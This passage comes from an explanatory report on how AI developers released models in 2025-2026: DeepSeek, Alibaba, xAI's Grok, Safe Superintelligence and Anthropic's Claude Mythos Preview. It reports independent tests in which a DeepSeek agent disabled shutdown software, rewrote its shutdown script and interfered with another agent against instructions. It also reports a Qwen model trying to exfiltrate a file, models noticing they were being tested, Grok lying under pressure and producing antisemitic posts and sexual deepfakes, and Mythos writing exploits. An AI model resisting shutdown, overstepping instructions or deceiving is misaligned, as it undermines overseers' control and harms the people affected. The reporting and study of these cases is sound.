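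In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and disclose more about them. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments earlier that year but, like Mistral, had not published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline.

### Why they publish weights

Chinese developers came to open weights partly by building on other developers' models. According to Stanford HAI, many laboratories built their first models on Meta's Llama after ChatGPT appeared. They could do so only because Meta had released the weights.

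The most obvious reason for Chinese developers to publish their models' weights is to reach users abroad. A bank in Europe may hesitate to send its documents to a server in Beijing, but it can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her *Straits Times* column "No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)" (2026) that start-ups and research institutions around the world now depend on these models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. Publishing weights also lets a company reach users it has too few chips to serve, which matters because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips.

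DeepSeek also argues that open weights speed up academic research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports the company's claim that openness strengthens society's overall defences.

DeepSeek says it aims for "technological inclusivity". One of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, was blunter in a personal blog post of September 2026, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions. He wanted the most advanced systems to be open and cheap, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He also expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, but kept working on it because he thought other companies would get there even if he stopped. Dario Amodei, of the rival company Anthropic, reached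 a similar conclusion about the race. Liu was not speaking for DeepSeek, but his post spread widely.

These reasons suit companies whose models trail the best ones. The developer of the best model can charge for it, while a developer that is behind may gain more from having many others build on its model. If that is why a company publishes its weights, it has less reason to do so as it catches up.

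### What independent tests found

Critics first worried about data and censorship. In early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or barred it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Those restrictions concern the hosted service, which sends what people type to China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, later found security and censorship risks in the models themselves, which remain when people download the weights and run them elsewhere.

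Chinese groups have also tested Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT classed one as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium, so the other two were in worse categories. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so users could not tell which models to avoid.

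Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, a version that DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. The model acted as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. In one evaluation, it learned that software was about to shut it down, and it disabled that software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long-running task, it stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including blackmail.

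The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and did not resist a clear order. That is reassuring when the user thinks to give the order. Fangcun's findings are more credible because it used DeepSeek's public interface and took no money from the company. But it warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the model could behave better or worse in normal use.

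In November, Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without them and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without those safeguards unless they build their own.

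### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek will now approve a model's hosted service and its open weights separately. It sorts each model into one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading hosted models.

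| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading hosted ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines |

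DeepSeek assigns a model a level in each of four areas instead of an overall score, since a model that is mediocre on average could still lead the world in one area, such as persuasion. Before it publishes any weights, it will test the model in all four areas without the filters of its hosted service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that this reflects how people could run the model.

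This rule applies the incremental part of iterative deployment to open weights. A model that is a little better than what people can already download faces some extra checks, and one that jumps to the frontier faces many more. As with Meta's framework, the baseline rises when a rival publishes a stronger model, so a DeepSeek model that was L2 last month can become L1. If several companies each applied this rule, they could take turns raising the baseline.

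The tests also seem to remove only the filters outside the model. A more demanding test would first fine-tune the model itself to stop refusing requests, as researchers did with Llama 2.

The policy relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits. DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek says that the staff who evaluate safety will be independent of those who manage releases. Liu (the journalist, not the researcher) doubted that companies would keep such promises when they conflict with business. The policy does commit DeepSeek to stating in each future model card which risks it assessed and why it published the model, and outsiders will be able to check these statements in the next few releases.

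### Alibaba closes its best model

Alibaba did not release the weights of its best model, Qwen4-Max, and did not describe the decision as a safety measure. It opened the 2.4-trillion-parameter model to a limited preview on 11 November 2026 and to all cloud customers five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Withholding the weights was closer to a return to Alibaba's earlier practice than to the break with earlier Qwen flagships that Stan (2026) described in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published, as a Korean forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), points out.

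Alibaba keeps its flagship model closed but still releases the weights of smaller ones. By 4 December it had released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run locally, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Meta adopted the same approach, as did Mistral for a time.

Alibaba said more about the safety of Qwen4-Max than Chinese developers usually do at launch. It had removed training data on attacking computer systems while keeping data on defending them, and had added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its tests found no sign that the model would greatly increase anyone's ability to do dangerous things. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) adds that the model's score for writing secure code rose from 8% to 14.7%, which is still poor. Shortly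 before the launch, in October, Alibaba's Canadian competitor Cohere said that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment.

### How far behind the best closed models

In mid-2025, *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at less than three months, down from more than a year, based on an index of seven benchmarks. The gap has probably widened since. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November 2026 that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. He blamed US chip export controls, China's immature alternatives to those chips, and a crackdown on the distillation of American models.

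Both figures cover Chinese models in general, and Ahmed's is an upper limit, so neither exactly measures how far open models trail closed ones. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, though, so nine months is a reasonable guess at the worst case. Results on individual tests can be very different. In charts that Alibaba published with Qwen4-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Qwen4-Max at 48.5.

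Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. A downloadable model nine months behind it would have similar skills around January 2027. The delay gives companies a chance to fix their software before the weights come out, though the weights would be just as dangerous once released.

### Beijing and Washington

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models in talks attended by Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), and concern about Mythos had added to the pressure for restrictions. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported the same week that analysts thought a change of policy might be close, as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap with the frontier.

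On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster cautions against reading this as a decision, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The export rules Beijing proposed in October would not restrict most open releases. Thorbecke thinks Beijing has made clear that it can stop open releases but has not done so.

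The US government has not banned Chinese open models either. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), the government had not put any of their developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation as of mid-October. It had turned to bans on government purchases and to support for American open models, while Anthropic changed its interface to make Claude's reasoning harder to copy. In August, nearly 200 Silicon Valley firms asked the White House not to restrict access to Chinese weights, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta sent letters against premature rules on open models, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) in China's official Science and Technology Daily.

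## xAI's fast releases of Grok

Like Chinese developers, xAI has released models quickly and documented them late. Its founder, Elon Musk, co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on any model more powerful than GPT-4, and he started xAI the same year. On 3 November 2023 xAI launched a chatbot called Grok, which it described as "a very early beta product" after two months of training and expected to improve every week.

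### Eleven versions in under three years

The table leaves out smaller and specialised versions.

| Version | Release | Time since the previous one | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | | Published March 2024 |
| Grok-1.5 | 15 May 2024 | 6 months | Not published |
| Grok-2 | 20 August 2024 | 3 months | Published August 2025, as Grok 2.5 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 6 months | Not published |
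| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5 months | Not published |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 4 months | Not published |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 3 months | Not published |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 2 months | Not published |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 3 months | Not published |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 5 weeks | Not published |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 6 weeks | Not published |

At first only selected paying subscribers to X, Musk's social network, could use Grok. Free users got access in December 2024, thirteen months after the launch, but they got Grok 3 within three days of its release. Anyone on X can also mention Grok in a post and get a public reply. While only the user sees a bad answer from most chatbots, everyone on X can see Grok's public mistakes, including xAI and people who never chose to use it.

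The steps between Grok releases have varied in size. Musk said that xAI used ten times as much computing power to train Grok 3 as Grok-2. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, reports a score of 61 on a general index of model ability, up from 56 for Grok 4.5 and one point below Claude Fable 5. Six weeks later, Grok 4.7 used a larger underlying model and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 20.3% to 38%. That is a big improvement for xAI's customers, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had already scored 57.9%.

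xAI has also become more selective about who goes first. It launched Grok 4.5 through programming tools and its API, and not in the European Union. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), only invited cybersecurity partners can use that model's offensive hacking abilities, for defence research.

### Publishing weights after a delay

xAI published Grok-1's weights on 17 March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, four and a half months after the chatbot appeared. Grok 2.5 followed in August 2025, about a year after Grok-2 and a month after Grok 4, under a licence that restricts commercial use.

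Offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights is a form of staged release, although OpenAI staged GPT-2 differently, by model size. The developer can still change the model during the hosted period, and the irreversible step of publishing the weights comes last, as with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Waiting also reduces the danger that the weights add, because other developers will probably have published a stronger model by then. Anyone could already download DeepSeek's R1 by August 2025, so Grok 2.5's weights gave attackers little that was new.

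Delaying the publication of a model's weights is a safety check only if the developer uses the delay to decide whether to publish them at all. xAI's safety framework of August 2025, issued in the same month as the Grok 2.5 weights, sets no separate condition for publishing weights, whereas DeepSeek's later policy does. xAI also does not seem to follow a schedule. Grok 3 is now almost two years old, and its weights are still private. The delay also makes outside research less useful, since most users have moved on to another model by the time researchers can examine the old one closely.

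### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, although at the Seoul summit it had made the same promise of disclosure as Google, whose card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no answer from xAI on whether a card existed.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether proper testing by xAI would have shown a need for more safeguards. Al-Sibai reports in *Ring The Alarm* that Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak added that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Their employers had an interest in the criticism, and OpenAI had also released models ahead of their cards. But xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the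 Center for AI Safety, did not dispute that the results were missing, and said only that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and it shows why the results mattered. On a test of practical virology, human experts average 22.1%. The version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps scored 71%. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and said that it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. A high score shows knowledge and does not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon. Still, the public used the model for six weeks while outsiders had no way to judge the risk. The card describes the Grok 4 that customers had in August, so it does not establish which filters were running on 9 July.

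xAI has been quicker since then, though not consistently. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carries the date of that model's launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, about two months after the model appeared. The company dated SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) to launch day and then corrected several results five days later, including those on honesty, self-harm and malicious hacking. Anyone who relied on the card in the first week had some wrong figures.

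### What xAI's safety framework promises

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) came out in February 2025, in time for the deadline that Mistral and Zhipu missed. But it applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover anything xAI was about to release. xAI promised an update within three months and took six.

The full version of xAI's framework, published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, sets two numerical conditions for release (xAI, 2025). A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. Both conditions measure how a model behaves, usually with its safeguards on. Unlike Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks, xAI's sets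 no level of ability at which the company must hold a model back.

Eight days later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that its dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. xAI argued in the model card that this was not a serious concern, because the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. That may be true of this model, but xAI had waived its own limit within two weeks of setting it, without saying so.

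In the framework, xAI also argued for learning from use. It wrote that it can observe risks and respond rapidly because Grok answers in public on X, which makes public use "an accelerant" for finding and reducing them. xAI (2025) repeated the claim in a revision dated 30 December, written to comply with a new California law on catastrophic risks.

The current version, in force since 30 June 2026, requires safety evaluations before public release and adds manipulation to the risks xAI assesses (xAI, 2026). It drops the two numerical limits, so outsiders can no longer check a release against them as they could with Grok Code Fast 1. It also drops the "accelerant" passage, though xAI still lists comments on X among its ways of detecting incidents.

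### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, whose answers he had considered too liberal. xAI gave it new instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain.

Users noticed within hours, and xAI began deleting posts and stopped Grok's text replies the same day. Musk said the chatbot had been "too eager to please". On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update to code separate from the language model. The update had run for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI removed the code and promised to publish the new instructions.

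xAI launched Grok 4 the day after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted that the hour-long presentation did not mention the posts. Soon after, when users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the web and repeated the joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views. xAI changed the model's instructions again within a week.

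Governments had little part in fixing Grok. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok over posts insulting the president, and Poland's digital affairs minister asked the European Union to investigate. The US General Services Administration, which buys services for federal agencies, cancelled its plan to give staff access to Grok. But the company had already disabled the replies, and the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million that month.

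Judged by speed, this is one of the better results for early public release, but xAI probably did not need the public to find the fault. Testing the updated chatbot on a few dozen provocative posts would very likely have revealed it. xAI had also had a warning in May 2025, when an unauthorised change to the instructions made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company fixed that within hours and began publishing the instructions, yet two months later another change to them caused a worse failure. *The New York Times* reported that xAI restored an instruction to be "politically incorrect" on 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts.

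### Sexualised images of real people

Grok gained the ability to edit photographs in March 2025. By May, people were reporting that users could post a woman's picture, ask Grok to undress her, and get an altered image in a public reply. In July, xAI launched a separate image and video tool with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content, and users immediately got around its protections against fake nudes.

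In late December 2025, requests of this kind became popular on X. One 24-hour count in early January put Grok's output at 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Some were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had earlier tested Bard, for an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

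xAI had foreseen at least part of this danger. The Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 cards both list filters against requests for child sexual abuse material, but they describe the language models and give no test of the photo editor. The December framework, which xAI updated while the images were spreading, deals mainly with disasters that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A harm to thousands of individuals fell outside its main concern.

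xAI corrected the problem late and in stages. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use the "Edit image" button or the separate app. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Twelve days later, reporters found that it still did. In March xAI restricted its image tool to subscribers, but in June Grok was still producing and hosting sexual deepfakes. CNN (2026) wrote that the images had continued "for weeks" before the company stepped in, but the first reports date from May 2025.

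Regulators did much more than they had in July:

| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Blocked Grok in January and restored it within about three weeks, after promises of new safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Opened investigations by the communications and data protection regulators |
| France | Searched X's Paris offices in February |
| California | Opened an investigation, and 35 state attorneys general asked xAI to stop the images |
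| Canada | Found in June that xAI had broken privacy law |
| European Union | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce the risks they create |

The EU also banned AI tools for making fake nudes, starting in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones, and treats the unfinished investigation as the test.

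### Whether public release brought the corrections

Advocates of incremental release expect users to find faults the developer missed, and the developer to then correct them. xAI has done this well at times. In July 2026 a researcher, Tinh Dang, reported that xAI's programming tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company, including passwords and files they had told it not to open. xAI switched this off from its own servers the same day, which it could do because the tool depended on a hosted service. OpenAI had cited this kind of control as a reason to offer its models through an API.

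In the image scandal, by contrast, xAI was slow to act on what it knew. Grok posted the altered photographs in public, and journalists had described the problem eight months earlier. xAI also advertised sexual content as a feature, whereas leaking customers' code or praising Hitler had no commercial value. Developers get feedback from use whether or not they want to act on it, and in this case the stronger pressure came from governments that could block the service.

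Most of the people harmed were not Grok's users. A user who gets a false answer can complain or switch to another chatbot, but a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered never agreed to take part in testing Grok. xAI also cannot recall copies of the image that others have saved, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. Early release is easier to defend when mistakes affect people who chose to try the product and when the developer can undo them.

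xAI's documents have improved since July 2025, but much of the improvement answers critics at other laboratories and laws in California and Europe, and rivals' documents improved as well. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking still gave the company a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

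## Safe Superintelligence's plan to release nothing before superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) deliberately released nothing while xAI was releasing eleven versions of Grok in under three years. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded SSI in June 2024 and planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker models first.

Sutskever had seen incremental release firsthand at OpenAI, where he was a co-founder and chief scientist and contributed to the GPT models. He took part in the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and left the following year.

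### The founding statement

Safe Superintelligence set out its plan in *Superintelligence is within reach*, a statement of about 200 words that introduces "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". The founders wrote that their single focus meant "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and that their business model insulated safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

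SSI planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and summed this up as a way to "scale in peace". It therefore rejects early and incremental release but still aims to build very powerful AI quickly. Its statement doesn't define a safe superintelligence, provide a test of whether safety is ahead, or name anyone who would decide that the product was ready. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind are open to criticism on many points, but they at least list dangerous abilities and what each company will do about them.

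The plan also left open how the company would fund itself without customers. Fortune (2024) wrote at the time that the founders had not explained how they would pay the bills and earn a return for investors while building a superintelligence with robust guardrails. Seventeen months later, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

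### The argument for staying out of the market

Sutskever gave his reasons in that interview, which Patel published in November 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*. He argued that once a company sells a model, customers compare it with rival models, so the company has to respond to whatever its rivals release. Sutskever called this "the rat race" and said that it forces companies into difficult trade-offs. He did not say in the interview that companies trade away safety, but the founding statement names safety first among the things SSI wanted to protect. A launch brings in money at once, while the benefit of another month of testing is hard to see, so companies tend to choose the launch. A company with no customers doesn't face that choice and can, in Sutskever's words, "come out only when we are ready, and not before".

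Other developers' conduct supports this argument well up to a point. OpenAI's staff reportedly had two weeks to ship ChatGPT, and Google launched Bard after its own reviewers had judged it unready. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because competitors might not pause. These cases show that competition shortens testing and weakens promises, but not that companies with products do less safety work overall, since their revenue also pays for safety research on large models.

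Staying out of the market also removes only some of the competitive pressure. If being first to superintelligence matters, a laboratory with no customers still has a reason to hurry when a rival pulls ahead. It would feel that pressure most when it was deciding whether its only product was safe, with no earlier launches to learn from.

Sutskever also argued that having no products lets SSI put more of its money into research. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its competitors. He said that they use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and that they also need salespeople, as well as engineers and researchers to build product features. As a result, he said, the gap in research budgets is much smaller than the gap in total funding. Patel objected that OpenAI was estimated to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised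 in total.

Sutskever answered that OpenAI's research was spread over many projects, and that showing a new idea works does not require the largest computers. He gave the example of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, whose inventors used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. But he accepted that much more computing power helps a company build the best system, and SSI sought it within the year.

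### What nobody learns from an unreleased system

Patel asked why it would be better to build a superintelligence directly when OpenAI and Anthropic argue that weaker systems let the public get used to AI and prepare. Sutskever's reply included an argument against his own plan. He said a person can read an essay about what AI will do and find it interesting, but seeing an AI do those things is "incomparable", which suggests that a company can't warn people about powerful AI just by describing it.

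Patel also could not think of another field in which people had made a product safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different, especially as nobody yet knows how people will interact with it.

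The comparison with aircraft is strong for ordinary faults but weaker for the disasters that worry SSI's founders. An aircraft maker survives a crash and can change the next aircraft, while people might be unable to correct a superintelligence that had escaped their control. Learning from failure works when the failures are small enough to recover from. Weaker systems usually fail in ways people can recover from, which is also the best reason to start with them.

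How much anyone would learn from the weaker systems depends on how closely they resemble the later ones. OpenAI's doctrine assumes continuous progress. Sutskever believes that the methods other companies now use will "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody yet knows how to build the system he has in mind. He thinks the missing piece is reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar situations, and that people are dramatically better at this than current models. If he is right, some lessons from today's chatbots may not apply to SSI's eventual product. This may be his best defence of the straight shot, though he did not use it.

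Sutskever told Patel that he would release a superintelligence gradually even if SSI went straight for one. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," he said, and the only question was what to release first. So he rejected releasing early and in small steps before the first product, but not releasing that product in stages.

The later stages of release are especially important for the product Sutskever describes, because part of its training would take place after release, by trial and error. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Tests before release would therefore not cover what it learned afterwards. Patel pointed out that copies of such a model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned,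 which people cannot do. The combined model might become superintelligent through wide use alone. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in that case but found its speed hard to predict. A slow widening of access might therefore still produce a fast rise in ability.

SSI's secrecy does the public little harm as long as other companies keep releasing models. People can get used to AI through ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and SSI can study how those products fail without having any of its own. But if every developer followed SSI's plan, schools, employers and legislators would have nothing to prepare with until the first superintelligence arrived.

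### Sutskever's partial change of mind

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding day-to-day competition but gave two reasons the company might change course. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. He forecast that an AI that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years (2030 to 2045), which is many years for a company to go without income. The other reason was the value of having the best AI "out there impacting the world".

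Later in the conversation he said that his thinking had changed over the past year, and that he now placed more importance on AI being "deployed incrementally and in advance". He thought that most people who work on AI struggle to imagine future systems, because these will differ so much from what they see every day, and so "you've got to be showing the thing". He compared them to a young person who can discuss being old and frail, and try to imagine it, but soon returns to a reality in which it isn't so.

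Sutskever mainly wants people to see how powerful AI is, because he expects that to change their behavior, whereas OpenAI's argument from its experience with GPT-3 was about watching users to find faults. He predicted that fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety, as he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had started to do in a small way, and that governments and the public would want to act. He also expected AI companies to become "much more paranoid" once their systems' mistakes no longer made them seem weak.

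ChatGPT's release partly supports this, because it alerted regulators but also made rival companies speed up. Sutskever expects a breakthrough like the one he is looking for to have a similar effect. Rivals would not learn from its release how to copy it, he said, but they would know that "something different is possible" and would try to work out how. SSI can postpone that reaction by staying silent, but revealing a large advance after years of silence could make the reaction stronger.

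Sutskever said only that his new view "may back-propagate into the plans of our company", meaning that it might eventually change SSI's strategy. He did not announce a model, a date or a new policy. Twelve months later, outsiders still had no sign that the strategy had changed.

### Money, rumours and no release

Safe Superintelligence has raised amounts that usually go to firms with customers. The table combines the company's announcements with the funding history in FutureSearch's forecast, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

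| Date | Amount raised | Company's reported value | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and others |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks led the round |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

Although the company had no products, Meta tried to buy it in 2025. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused, but that Gross, a co-founder, "in some sense said yes" and left for Meta, the only person from SSI to do so. In Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that he was now chief executive and wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

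The Nvidia deal was SSI's largest. The two firms announced it on 27 July 2026 and said that access to Nvidia's newest chips would raise SSI's computing power tenfold, which SSI expected to take no more than 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia (2026) did not state how much it invested. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", and the announcement repeated the "straight-shot" description from 2024. Nvidia said it invested after getting rare access to SSI's closely guarded research. It is the only outside company known to have publicly vouched for that research, and it also sells chips to SSI.

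A month later, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model by about the end of August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported this along with speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading a document, which would fit Sutskever's interest in learning after release. Eliabayev, an AI consultant, warned in the same article that constant learning might change the model's nature "in an unexpected way". SSI did not comment. By early December 2026, two and a half years after its founding, the company had released no model, product or research paper.

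Globes also wrote, without giving a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The claim is plausible, and it concerns the weakest part of the founding statement. Investors can wait longer than customers, but they also expect a return, and a company with no revenue depends on them completely.

SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs some 50 people without selling anything. Few founders could repeat this, because investors were paying largely for Sutskever's record. Outsiders cannot judge whether the money has improved safety. SSI has published neither its tests nor its safety work, so they cannot compare its tests with other developers' or check that its safety work is ahead of its capabilities.

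SSI may have a strong model that it is holding back, as Anthropic did in 2022, or it may still be doing the early research that any company does in private. Its commitment will be tested only when it has a system that people would pay for.

In the autumn of 2026, FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would publicly release or announce anything before the end of the year at 8%, down from 38% in August. It gave a 42% chance that SSI would release nothing through 2028, a 30% chance that a research publication or demonstration would come first, and a 21% chance that a hosted model or API would. These figures are one forecaster's judgement. FutureSearch cited Sutskever's softer tone as a reason for not going lower, but it misdated the Patel interview to July 2026, which makes the change look more recent than it was. If a research paper comes first, other scientists could check SSI's ideas, but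 the public would still not have seen the AI itself, which Sutskever says it needs to see.

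## Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted releases of 2026

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, which has shown the public nothing, Anthropic published a detailed account of its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, but let only about 50 organisations use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, is more than 240 pages long and was the company's first for a model it had decided not to put on general sale.

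### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help. Anthropic's researchers used it to find thousands of serious zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

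To attack a computer, a hacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make the machine do something it shouldn't. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could write exploits for Firefox 147, a version of the web browser. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred.

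The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic had removed the sandbox that confines a web page's code, along with other defences. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. But Carlini and colleagues report that in other work the model linked four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

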